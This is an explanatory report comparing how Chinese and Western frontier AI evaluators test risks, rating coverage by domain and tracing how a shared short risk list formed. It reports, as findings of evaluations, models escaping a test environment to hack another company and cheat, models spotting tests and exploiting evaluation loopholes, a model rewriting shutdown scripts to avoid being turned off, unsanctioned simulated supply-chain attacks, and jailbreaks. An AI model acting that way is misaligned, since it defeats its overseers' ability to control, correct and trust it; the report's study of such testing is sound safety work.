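# AI risks that neither Chinese nor Western frontier evaluators test systematically

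## How frontier AI models are tested, and what counts as neglect

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. Current examples include OpenAI's GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini in the West, and Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek in China. These models write software, carry out long tasks and explain advanced science, so they can help people do serious harm. They also sometimes take actions nobody asked for. A frontier evaluation is a test for dangers this serious. Frontier evaluators are the developers, government institutes and independent bodies that run these tests.

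Evaluators organize their testing into risk domains, or classes of harm. In both China and the West, most of the effort goes to cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside effective human direction and people cannot readily correct them. Four other risks get far less attention. Multi-agent failures arise when several AI agents interact, and may not appear when evaluators test each agent alone. Slow societal harms build up across a population over months or years, for example in jobs, skills or mental health. Nuclear and radiological weapons are grouped with chemical and biological ones under the label CBRN, but evaluators test for them much less. Power concentration occurs when a person or small group uses AI to gain or keep power beyond the usual legal and social checks. How neglected these four risks are depends on what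 counts as a test and how much testing is enough.

### Kinds of test

The cheapest test is a set of questions with automatic scoring. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, released a set of chemistry questions called DualChem with the US government's testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions on work that could serve good or bad ends. Scale tested about 30 models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. The models answered most of the questions they flagged as potentially dual-use. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn the answers to tests that circulate widely.

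Agent tasks come closer to real work. The evaluator gives the model a computer, some tools and a goal, and records how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must exploit a software flaw to reach a hidden piece of text. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had a 71.4% success rate on the expert tasks. AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), it tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose by about the same amount each time the computing budget for an attempt was multiplied by a given factor, with no plateau observed. A low score may therefore result as much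 from a small budget as from a weak model.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model or defeat its safeguards. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards across many different requests) even against the best-defended systems. Red-teaming is better at proving that a weakness exists than at ruling one out, because the next attacker may have more skill or time.

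Human uplift trials are the most expensive tests and the most direct measure of what a model adds to a person's abilities. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model, compared with the other tools they already have, so researchers give one group the model and another group only ordinary tools. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno of the Washington think tank, cites two such trials in biology. In one, nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did the laboratory work, and access to AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed the several stages. Both results can be right, because writing a protocol is a different task from making it work in a laboratory.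 The models in the laboratory trial are also now well over a year old.

### Capability, propensity and effects in the world

All of these methods can be used in capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when pushed to do its best, while propensity evaluations measure what it tends to do when it has a choice. A model may be able to write an attack but never do so unasked, or it may break rules constantly but lack the skill to cause much damage. AISI tests both capability and propensity. Its capture-the-flag tasks measure capability. On propensity, it reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

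A test of a model's capabilities sometimes becomes a test of its behaviour by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS notes that the episode showed both dangerous capability and misaligned behaviour.

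Capability and propensity results are both less reliable than a percentage makes them look. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The problem is probably worse for propensity, because good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of how a model behaves unobserved.

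Testing a model is also different from measuring its effects in the world. The British government's announcement of AISI's first survey of results, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), described the results as coming from controlled tests, not real-world use. As of mid-2026, the institute's cyber ranges had no active defenders, and AISI pointed out that most valuable targets do have them. CSIS likewise points out that a model can produce propaganda in bulk, but that political influence also takes an audience and access to platforms.

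Researchers have to watch what happens after release to learn about a model's effects. AISI did some of this when it studied what people have AI agents do by analysing 177,000 tools that the agents use. Such work is valuable, but it is counted separately from model testing here. For example, a study of how chatbots have changed hiring may establish a real harm without giving a developer a way to tell whether next month's model will make it worse.

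### From a result to a safeguard

A test score matters only if someone has decided beforehand how to respond to it. Developers set this out in a safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines as a corporate policy that outlines how the company manages risk and justifies why the remaining risk is acceptable. The nonprofit evaluator METR introduced the idea in 2023. As of December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with such a policy, none from mainland China.

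Developers usually start from a threat model, an explicit account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and what the AI contributes. From this they derive a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold the model back, and then they test whether the model has reached it. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then put robust safeguards in place before deployment. At the "Critical" threshold, for example if the model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. Anthropic pairs "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards", and Google DeepMind uses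 "Critical Capability Levels". Companies often revise these frameworks, and most such commitments remain voluntary, although California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

Chinese frameworks use red lines to mark unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines to mark early warnings. Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, used these lines to sort models into zones. Models in the green zone can be deployed routinely with monitoring, those in the yellow zone need stronger mitigation and controlled deployment, and those in the red zone require a halt to development or deployment.

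Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Once it has released the weights, it can do neither, and users can remove the safeguards, so testing before release matters more. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers of open-weight models should set more conservative thresholds for action before release.

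*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Model tests supply evidence for the third stage, analysis, so a risk that nobody picks out during identification goes untested, however good the available methods are.

### Who does the testing

Three Western developers do much of the published testing of frontier AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tests under its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has a Frontier Safety Framework.

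The British and American governments have testing bodies of very different strength. Britain founded AISI in 2023, and it had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The American body began as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the Commerce Department and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and that its officials were informally asked to report to the White House. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed news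 of a plan to transfer three of the center's senior officials there.

Among independent Western evaluators, METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, in London, tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. SecureBio, an American biosecurity nonprofit, writes tests of practical biological knowledge.

The largest published evaluations in China come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise, writes risk frameworks with Chinese developers and runs a platform that tracks risks in models from many companies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, also tests models. So does the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whose researchers released a set of tests in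 *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

Two other Chinese bodies come up often in this field, but neither tests models. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network, describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA mainly served to represent China abroad and did not evaluate models itself. Members such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory did, although the quality of their evaluations was sometimes unclear. TC260, a national standards committee, writes guidance, including the AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026.

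### A scale of coverage

To say that evaluators "test for" a risk can mean almost anything, from a line in a policy to a trial that delays a product. A scale of four steps separates the cases:

1. A framework names the risk.
2. Researchers have probed it in one-off studies.
3. Evaluators test each major new model for it by a stated method, and the results can affect a decision. This is systematic testing.
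4. The results feed into a threshold with stated consequences.

A domain counts as neglected when neither China nor the West reaches step 3. The scale measures attention, not quality, so a mediocre test run at every release ranks above an excellent study that nobody repeats. It also relies on public evidence, so a risk that a government tests for in secret would look neglected. This is a practical concern given the American centre's silence.

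Cyber offence is an example of a well-covered risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading Western developers, says every member has a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Chinese red lines also include cyber offence. These two facts settle step 1, and the study of seven models on two cyber ranges would be enough for step 2.

The West also reaches step 3. In 2026 AISI published cyber assessments of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and another, jointly with the American centre, of the Chinese model Kimi K3. In August the White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing hacking ability, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. A month later it had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

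For China, the case for step 3 rests on two programmes. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for cyber offence in July 2025 and again, with more complex scenarios, in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). Two rounds about seven months apart would not quite amount to a test of every major model, but Concordia AI's platform fills much of the gap. According to Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* (2025), the platform launched with a report for the third quarter of 2025 and follows models from 15 developers in four domains, including cyber offence. No developer has to act on its findings, but Concordia AI works directly with Shanghai AI Laboratory and with Z.AI, the maker of GLM, so the results can plausibly reach people who decide on releases.

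The two sides differ more at step 4. Ten of the twelve policies on METR's list explicitly name cyber offence as a threat model, and OpenAI's policy ties it to the same High and Critical levels as biology. China has written red and yellow lines, but there is less evidence that they change what developers do. There are signs of change, though. In October 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that Kimi was curbing cyber offence. The West can fairly be placed at step 4, and China at step 3 with the beginnings of step 4.

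There are four competing explanations for why other serious risks sit lower on the scale. The first is that evaluators in both countries inherited the same short list of threat models and kept to it. Multi-agent failures are the omission that best fits this explanation. The second is that no test before release can measure harms that take years to build up across a society. The third is that there isn't much of a gap, because other bodies, some of them working in secret, already handle subjects such as nuclear weapons. The fourth is that politics keeps some risks out of testing, above all power concentration, because the governments and companies that run or pay for the tests would be among those under suspicion.

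## What Chinese and Western evaluators test now

As of late 2026, every large testing programme in China and the West covers biological and chemical weapons and some form of loss of control, and nearly all cover cyberattacks. Chinese evaluators test for manipulation more consistently than Western ones. Other risks get little or no testing, though Chinese researchers have tested whether AI agents will collude, and the US government has tested at least one company's models for nuclear knowledge.

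### Chinese evaluators

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and development, self-replication, and collusion. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. No model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, but that result is now out of date because the models were of the generation of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

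The laboratory assigned a risk zone to every area except collusion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* classes collusion as a systemic risk, and the researchers held that the relationship between a model's capability and the danger is not enough to assess such a risk. The zones determine whether a developer may deploy a model, so even a very bad result on the collusion test could not trigger any consequence. This matters because newer models had lower safety scores on collusion than older ones, a trend the researchers highlighted.

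The laboratory's second round, version 1.5 of February 2026, covered 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2. It updated five of the seven areas and had no new results for collusion or for biological and chemical risks. One skipped round is little to go on, since the laboratory skipped biological and chemical risks too. But another Chinese evaluator was already testing models regularly for those risks, and nobody was doing the same for collusion. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* did add a test of agents interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but the laboratory classified the test under uncontrolled AI research.

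The other regular evaluator is Concordia AI. Its monitoring platform started in 2025 with four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It combines each model's capability and safety scores into a risk index. Many of the tests are existing sets of questions. For loss of control, for example, the platform uses an honesty test as an early warning, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. The platform's first report, *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, found that the highest loss-of-control index had risen 50% in a year, more than in any other domain.

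Concordia AI published another quarterly report in May 2026, launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold. In November it still described the platform as assessing misuse and loss of control. Neither category obviously covers harms that arise from interactions between agents or build up across a society.

#### Which risks have red lines

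Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI also write the framework behind much of this testing. They published its second version, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, in July 2026. (It is easy to confuse with the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a 2025 document from the standards committee TC260.) Tse and colleagues, whose guide to open-weight models is a companion to it, list the domains with red lines:

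- cyber offence
- biological risks
- chemical risks
- large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation
- loss of control

The framework covers four broad categories of risk: misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks. All five red lines concern misuse or loss of control. Systemic risks have no red line, so the gap that left collusion without a zone in 2025 seems to remain in the new version.

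The method for drawing the lines probably partly explains this. The laboratory works out how a harm could happen by considering where the model operates, who or what might cause the harm, and what the model can do. This works well for a criminal who uses a model to attack a power grid, but less well for harm that comes from thousands of agents interacting, because no single model's ability marks where the danger begins.

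Tse and colleagues add a fourth factor, a society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm. On their account, a model crosses a threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable one year and unacceptable another. That idea could be useful for slow societal harms. However, their guide deliberately leaves out systemic risks and loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights makes either worse.

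#### The DeepSeek assessment

The most detailed recent Chinese evaluation of a single model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it, but had no part in designing the tests or interpreting the results, and could not veto the findings. The assessment covers the five domains that have red lines. Despite its title, none of them is for systemic risks as Shanghai AI Laboratory uses the term.

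Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best proprietary and open-weight models in every domain. The main concerns were cyberattacks and biology. The model can help users find and exploit software flaws, but it cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and may help users troubleshoot laboratory work. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's.

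The safeguards were the weaker part. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the domain. Additional guardrails recovered between 18 and 47 points. In tests of loss of control, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The 40% figure is more relevant to anyone who downloads the weights and runs the model without guardrails. Neither figure is very reliable, though, because Concordia AI often saw signs that the model recognised that it was being tested in this way.

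Concordia AI probably tested DeepSeek's model too late to influence the decision to release it, though the results could still affect later safeguards or the next model. The assessment appeared on 26 November 2026, while the model's version number suggests a date of 13 August. Concordia AI also compared the model with GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced on 14 August.

Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 is better evidence that Chinese testing can affect a launch. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited dual-use risks and first gave the model to vetted security partners in controlled settings. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI staff helped write that account, so it is not independent, but outsiders can observe a staged release.

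#### A much wider list

ForesightSafety Bench, from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is by far the broadest of the Chinese tests. Tong and colleagues divided safety into 20 pillars and 94 narrower dimensions and tested 22 models. Seven pillars cover basic safety, such as privacy and illegal use. Five cover robots, scientific research, social interaction, the environment, and catastrophic risks. The remaining eight cover sectors of the economy and the state, including finance, education, government services, and employment.

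Nominally, this covers several subjects that other evaluators leave out. But the tests in the employment pillar only measure how a model responds to prompts about work. They can catch a model that leaks an applicant's personal data, for example, but cannot show whether AI is reducing the number of jobs for young programmers. Nearly all the models did well on the sector tests, though this is not evidence that AI's effects on those sectors are benign. The models did much worse on agents' autonomy, science and catastrophic risks.

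Official Chinese guidance is also broad. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into those inherent in AI, those from its application, and secondary risks that follow from its use, and has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. These entries are enough for step 1 of the scale, but they do not show that anyone has turned the guidance into a test.

### Western evaluators

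Western developers publish much more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran and the results. The frameworks behind those tests change often. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of a grading exercise by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, used OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September.

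Developers largely agree on what belongs in these frameworks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that nearly all published frameworks set triggers for CBRN weapons and offensive cyber capabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most also address advanced autonomous behaviour, but only a minority include risks such as large-scale unlawful discrimination. Several developers added sections on manipulation, misalignment and self-replication in 2025. Google DeepMind, for instance, introduced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation that September.

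Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, records that the company has since revised two thresholds, one for the automation of AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. To assess loss of control, Anthropic uses a chain of claims, with evidence for each, rather than a benchmark score: that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken several of these claims at once.

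OpenAI's public account of its process, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), has a similar focus. It covers containing models during research, alignment tests and monitoring when staff use them, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. The company's main concerns are what a malicious user might do with a model and what the model might do by itself.

The government institutes have concentrated on the same core areas. AISI reported in December 2025 that models could outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, complete expert-level cyber tasks, and finish more than 40% of hour-long software tasks, up from less than 5% in late 2023. The software tasks are part of its work on autonomy, in which it tests for the skills a model would need to escape human control. The American centre has published little recently, and its known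 work in 2026 is on cyber offence and chemistry.

Independent companies make testing somewhat more regular. Gray Swan tests new releases and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 78 model reports and covered nine risk areas as of November 2026. The firm had tested 54 models for resistance to jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. A single attempt on Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a 5.7% chance of success in chemistry and 6.2% in biology. Gray Swan had tested only 20 models for cheating on ordinary tasks, which it classes as a loss-of-control risk, so even within the shared core, testing for misuse is further along than testing for misbehaviour.

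Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies' risk evaluations remained narrow in scope, that the tests had weak validity, and that external reviews were far from independent. The institute has long pressed for tougher action on catastrophic risk, so a harsh verdict is no surprise, but the finding on scope matches the companies' own documents.

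### Coverage by domain

The table rates each domain on the four-step scale. Step 3 means systematic testing, and step 4 means the results are also tied to a threshold. Each rating applies to the best-covered part of the domain and is based on public evidence up to early December 2026.

| Risk domain | China | Main Chinese evidence | West | Main Western evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 3, with the beginnings of 4 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 and February 2026; Concordia AI, November 2026; staged release of GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 4 | OpenAI's thresholds, April 2025; AISI's model assessments, 2026 |
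| Biological and chemical weapons | 3 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025; Concordia AI's platform, since 2025; Concordia AI, November 2026 | 4 | Anthropic, August 2026; AISI, December 2025; Gray Swan, November 2026 |
| Manipulation | Between 2 and 3 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 and February 2026; Concordia AI, November 2026 | 4 at Google DeepMind, lower elsewhere | Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 |
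| Loss of control | 3 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 and February 2026; Concordia AI's platform, since 2025 | 4 | Anthropic, August 2026; AISI, December 2025 |
| Multi-agent failures | 2 | Collusion test, July 2025; Moltbook test, February 2026 | 2 | Separate research projects; not among the usual framework domains, February 2026 |
| Slow societal harms | 1, arguably 2 | Tong and colleagues, 2026; TC260, September 2026 | Between 1 and 2 | Discrimination in a minority of frameworks, February 2026; separate studies of users |
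| Nuclear and radiological weapons | 1 | TC260's previous framework, 2025 | At least 2 | CBRN triggers in nearly all frameworks, August 2026; US government tests of Claude, since 2024 |
| Power concentration | 1 at most | Tse and colleagues, November 2026 | 1 at most | Anthropic, August 2026 |

Of the core risks, manipulation is tested least consistently. Chinese evaluators have tested for it in three published rounds, but Concordia AI's platform did not include it at launch, so it lacks the steady series of results that exists for biology. In the West, coverage depends on the developer.

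### The four risks outside the core

Chinese and Western researchers have both run experiments on multi-agent failures. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested whether several agents would cooperate in fraud, and later how agents fared among other agents online. But neither side has a standing test that evaluators repeat for each major model, with a result that could delay a release. China is slightly ahead in one respect, since Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of its main frontier evaluators and did the work as part of its general programme, although it had no established process for acting on the result.

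Slow societal harms are harder to rate because the rating depends on what counts as studying them. ForesightSafety Bench has pillars for employment and the environment, which could count as step 2, but it tests a model's responses, while these harms are changes in a population. On a stricter reading, China has named these harms but hasn't yet found a way to test a model for them. Western frameworks mostly leave them out, although researchers have studied chatbot users in separate projects. The subject gets plenty of policy attention in both places. For instance, Concordia AI's October 2026 newsletter covered AI's impact on employment.

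The two sides differ most on nuclear and radiological weapons. No Chinese evaluator's published domains include a separate nuclear one, although the Chinese government recognises the danger. TC260's 2025 framework warned about the spread of knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This is a sensible safeguard, but it does not measure what a finished model knows.

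Western frameworks with a CBRN trigger formally include nuclear and radiological weapons, but the published thresholds and results are mostly about biology and chemistry. Anthropic's revised threshold of August 2026 concerns biological and chemical weapons, as does OpenAI's High threshold. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's Claude for nuclear risks since 2024, but the details are not public, so the work could deserve a higher rating than step 2.

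Power concentration is the least covered of these risks. Tse and colleagues discuss the concentration of AI capability in a few rich firms, but only as an argument for releasing weights openly. They propose no test for whether a model would help someone seize power. ForesightSafety Bench includes power-seeking by AI systems, which is a different danger, because a model that doesn't seek power itself could still help a person who does. Anthropic comes closer by assessing the risk that someone has deliberately engineered misalignment into a model, which it concludes is low. A saboteur inside a company could use such a model to gain power, but a leader could do so by giving orders to an ordinary model.

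### How much the public evidence can show

All of these ratings could be too low, particularly for China, because companies could have run tests privately. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It matched published safety results to a specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine releases had such results at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

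The count shows a serious lack of disclosure, but it is a poor measure of how much testing takes place. It starts in 2021, before most of today's frontier tests existed, and an average of about 95 models per company must include many that were never near the frontier. It also includes only what developers disclosed, while much of China's published testing comes from third parties. Shanghai AI Laboratory's two rounds alone covered 16 Chinese models from seven of the nine companies.

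A company's failure to answer a survey can also give a misleading picture of its openness to testing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that DeepSeek, Alibaba and two Western companies, xAI and Mistral, had not answered the Future of Life Institute's latest survey. By November DeepSeek had paid for an outside assessment in five domains and allowed the unfavorable findings to be published.

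Unpublished work is more likely to change some ratings than others. States have reason to keep tests of AI models' nuclear risks secret, and the American tests of Claude prove that such work exists. China could have an undisclosed equivalent. Evaluators have less reason to hide a test of whether shopping agents collude, and a company that found its model had no effect on users' mental health would probably want to advertise that. For those two risks, the lack of published results is fairly good evidence that evaluators do little systematic testing. Power concentration is harder to judge, because a company or government that tested whether its own model would help its leaders evade legal checks might well prefer to keep the result private.

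## The view that both countries inherited the same short list of risks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) commits the companies that sign it to assess four risks in every advanced model: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the first version of their own framework in the same month. The red lines in its current version cover the same four risks, except for nuclear and radiological weapons.

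Two groups working independently in such different political systems would probably have produced lists that differed more. It seems more likely that a fairly small community of developers, officials and researchers drew up one list in 2023 and everyone who came later edited it. If so, a risk missing from the original would be missing everywhere, even if nobody in Beijing, London or San Francisco had decided it was unimportant.

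### How the list took shape

Developers wrote the first versions of this list. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 covered catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and models that could act and copy themselves autonomously. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. The EU's 2025 list is nearly the same, since its "loss of control" category is largely a broader name for the danger OpenAI called model autonomy.

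Between those two dates, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, along with the difficulty of controlling systems that do not follow human intentions. The declaration also mentions bias, privacy and human rights, but as concerns about AI in general. China had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks earlier and regards it as complementary to the declaration, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025).

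At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to explain what they would do if a model crossed one. These commitments did not change the list of risks, because they let each company decide which risks were severe. Companies could have chosen power concentration or damage to mental health, but most chose the risks that Anthropic and OpenAI had already written down, which helps explain why the published frameworks are so similar.

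The industry's list then got shorter. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Two months later the Frontier Model Forum published a taxonomy of the risks in its members' frameworks. Its three main headings were CBRN, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour, with none for manipulation.

The EU Code restored manipulation to the list. Its first draft, from November 2024, was broader, with six systemic risks that included large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. In the final text, discrimination is one of the optional risks, and the ability to automate AI research is one of many capabilities that may give rise to a risk.

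The Code seems to have influenced developers in turn. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the Code's terms "harmful manipulation" and "loss of control" as headings. A sample framework from METR (2025) treats the Code's four risks as primary and adds others only if the developer identifies them. The Code's influence on Google DeepMind is less clear. Flynn, King and Dragan's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) widened the company's set of risk domains and included a manipulation threshold. It came only two months after the Code, but the company may well have been planning the threshold anyway.

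So the drafters have argued mostly about borderline risks, especially whether manipulation belongs on the list. The EU's four compulsory risks and the Chinese red lines all appeared in some form in OpenAI's December 2023 framework.

### What the EU Code leaves to developers

The Code has the most detailed procedure of all these documents for finding risks not on the list. It is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It applies to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations belongs in that class. The safety chapter's drafters assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

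The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the Code's text, gives the full procedure. A developer has to assess the four specified risks whatever the model. It also has to look for others, first by listing risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code provides examples to draw on, including public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. The developer then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

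The Code therefore names power concentration and several slow societal harms. It covers multi-agent failures less directly, by listing a model's tendency to collude, fail to coordinate, or come into conflict with other AI systems among the possible *sources* of risk. A developer should consider these tendencies when it assesses a risk such as loss of control, but it does not have to treat multi-agent failure as a risk in its own right.

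Whether an optional risk makes the cut depends on two sets of criteria. Three are essential. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale. Six others only count in a risk's favour:

- it grows with the model's capabilities
- it grows with the model's reach
- it can materialise faster than people can respond
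- it can trigger other risks
- it is hard or impossible to reverse
- a few actors or events can cause disproportionate damage

Power concentration meets these criteria fairly well, since a small group could bring it about and the result would be hard to undo. Slow harms meet them less well. They grow with a model's reach and may be hard to reverse, but they are not fast, and many have difficulty meeting the first essential criterion. If a chatbot makes lonely people depend on it, a cheap model from last year might do so nearly as well as the newest one. A developer could then reasonably conclude that the risk is not specific to the frontier. In a statement published with the final text, the drafters urged the Commission to say clearly that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

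The Code's requirements also differ once a developer has identified a risk. For the four specified risks, the developer must define measurable tiers of model capabilities. For an optional risk, it may use other criteria if such tiers are unsuitable. That flexibility is sensible, because nobody has a good capability measure for damage to democracy. But it gives companies an incentive not to identify extra risks, since each one adds work for which no agreed method exists to the tests they already planned to run.

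The EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, could change this without rewriting the Code. When developers compile their lists, they have to take account of relevant information the office sends them, so a public notice on, say, collusion between agents would be hard to ignore.

### How the list reached China

Only one Chinese developer, Zhipu (now Z.AI), signed the Seoul commitments at the summit. Seven months later, in December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments that CAICT announced. Singer compared the two texts and found similar promises and sometimes identical language, which he considered good reason to believe that Seoul had directly inspired the Chinese version. The Chinese companies promised more on data security, infrastructure and open-source models, but much less on setting red lines in advance, which was Seoul's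 central idea.

CAICT's report on AI risk governance from the same month, *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), openly drew on international practice. It described how people around the world were coming to understand AI risk in similar ways.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI introduced the red lines in their July 2025 framework. Before then, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, China had engaged little with risks such as strategic deception and CBRN proliferation. The laboratory's first round of tests resembled American and British work in subjects and methods, and used Inspect, the evaluation software that AISI developed. Sharing software probably reinforces the shared list of risks, because an evaluator that adopts another's toolkit can reuse tests for the risks its makers cared about but has to build tests for any others from scratch.

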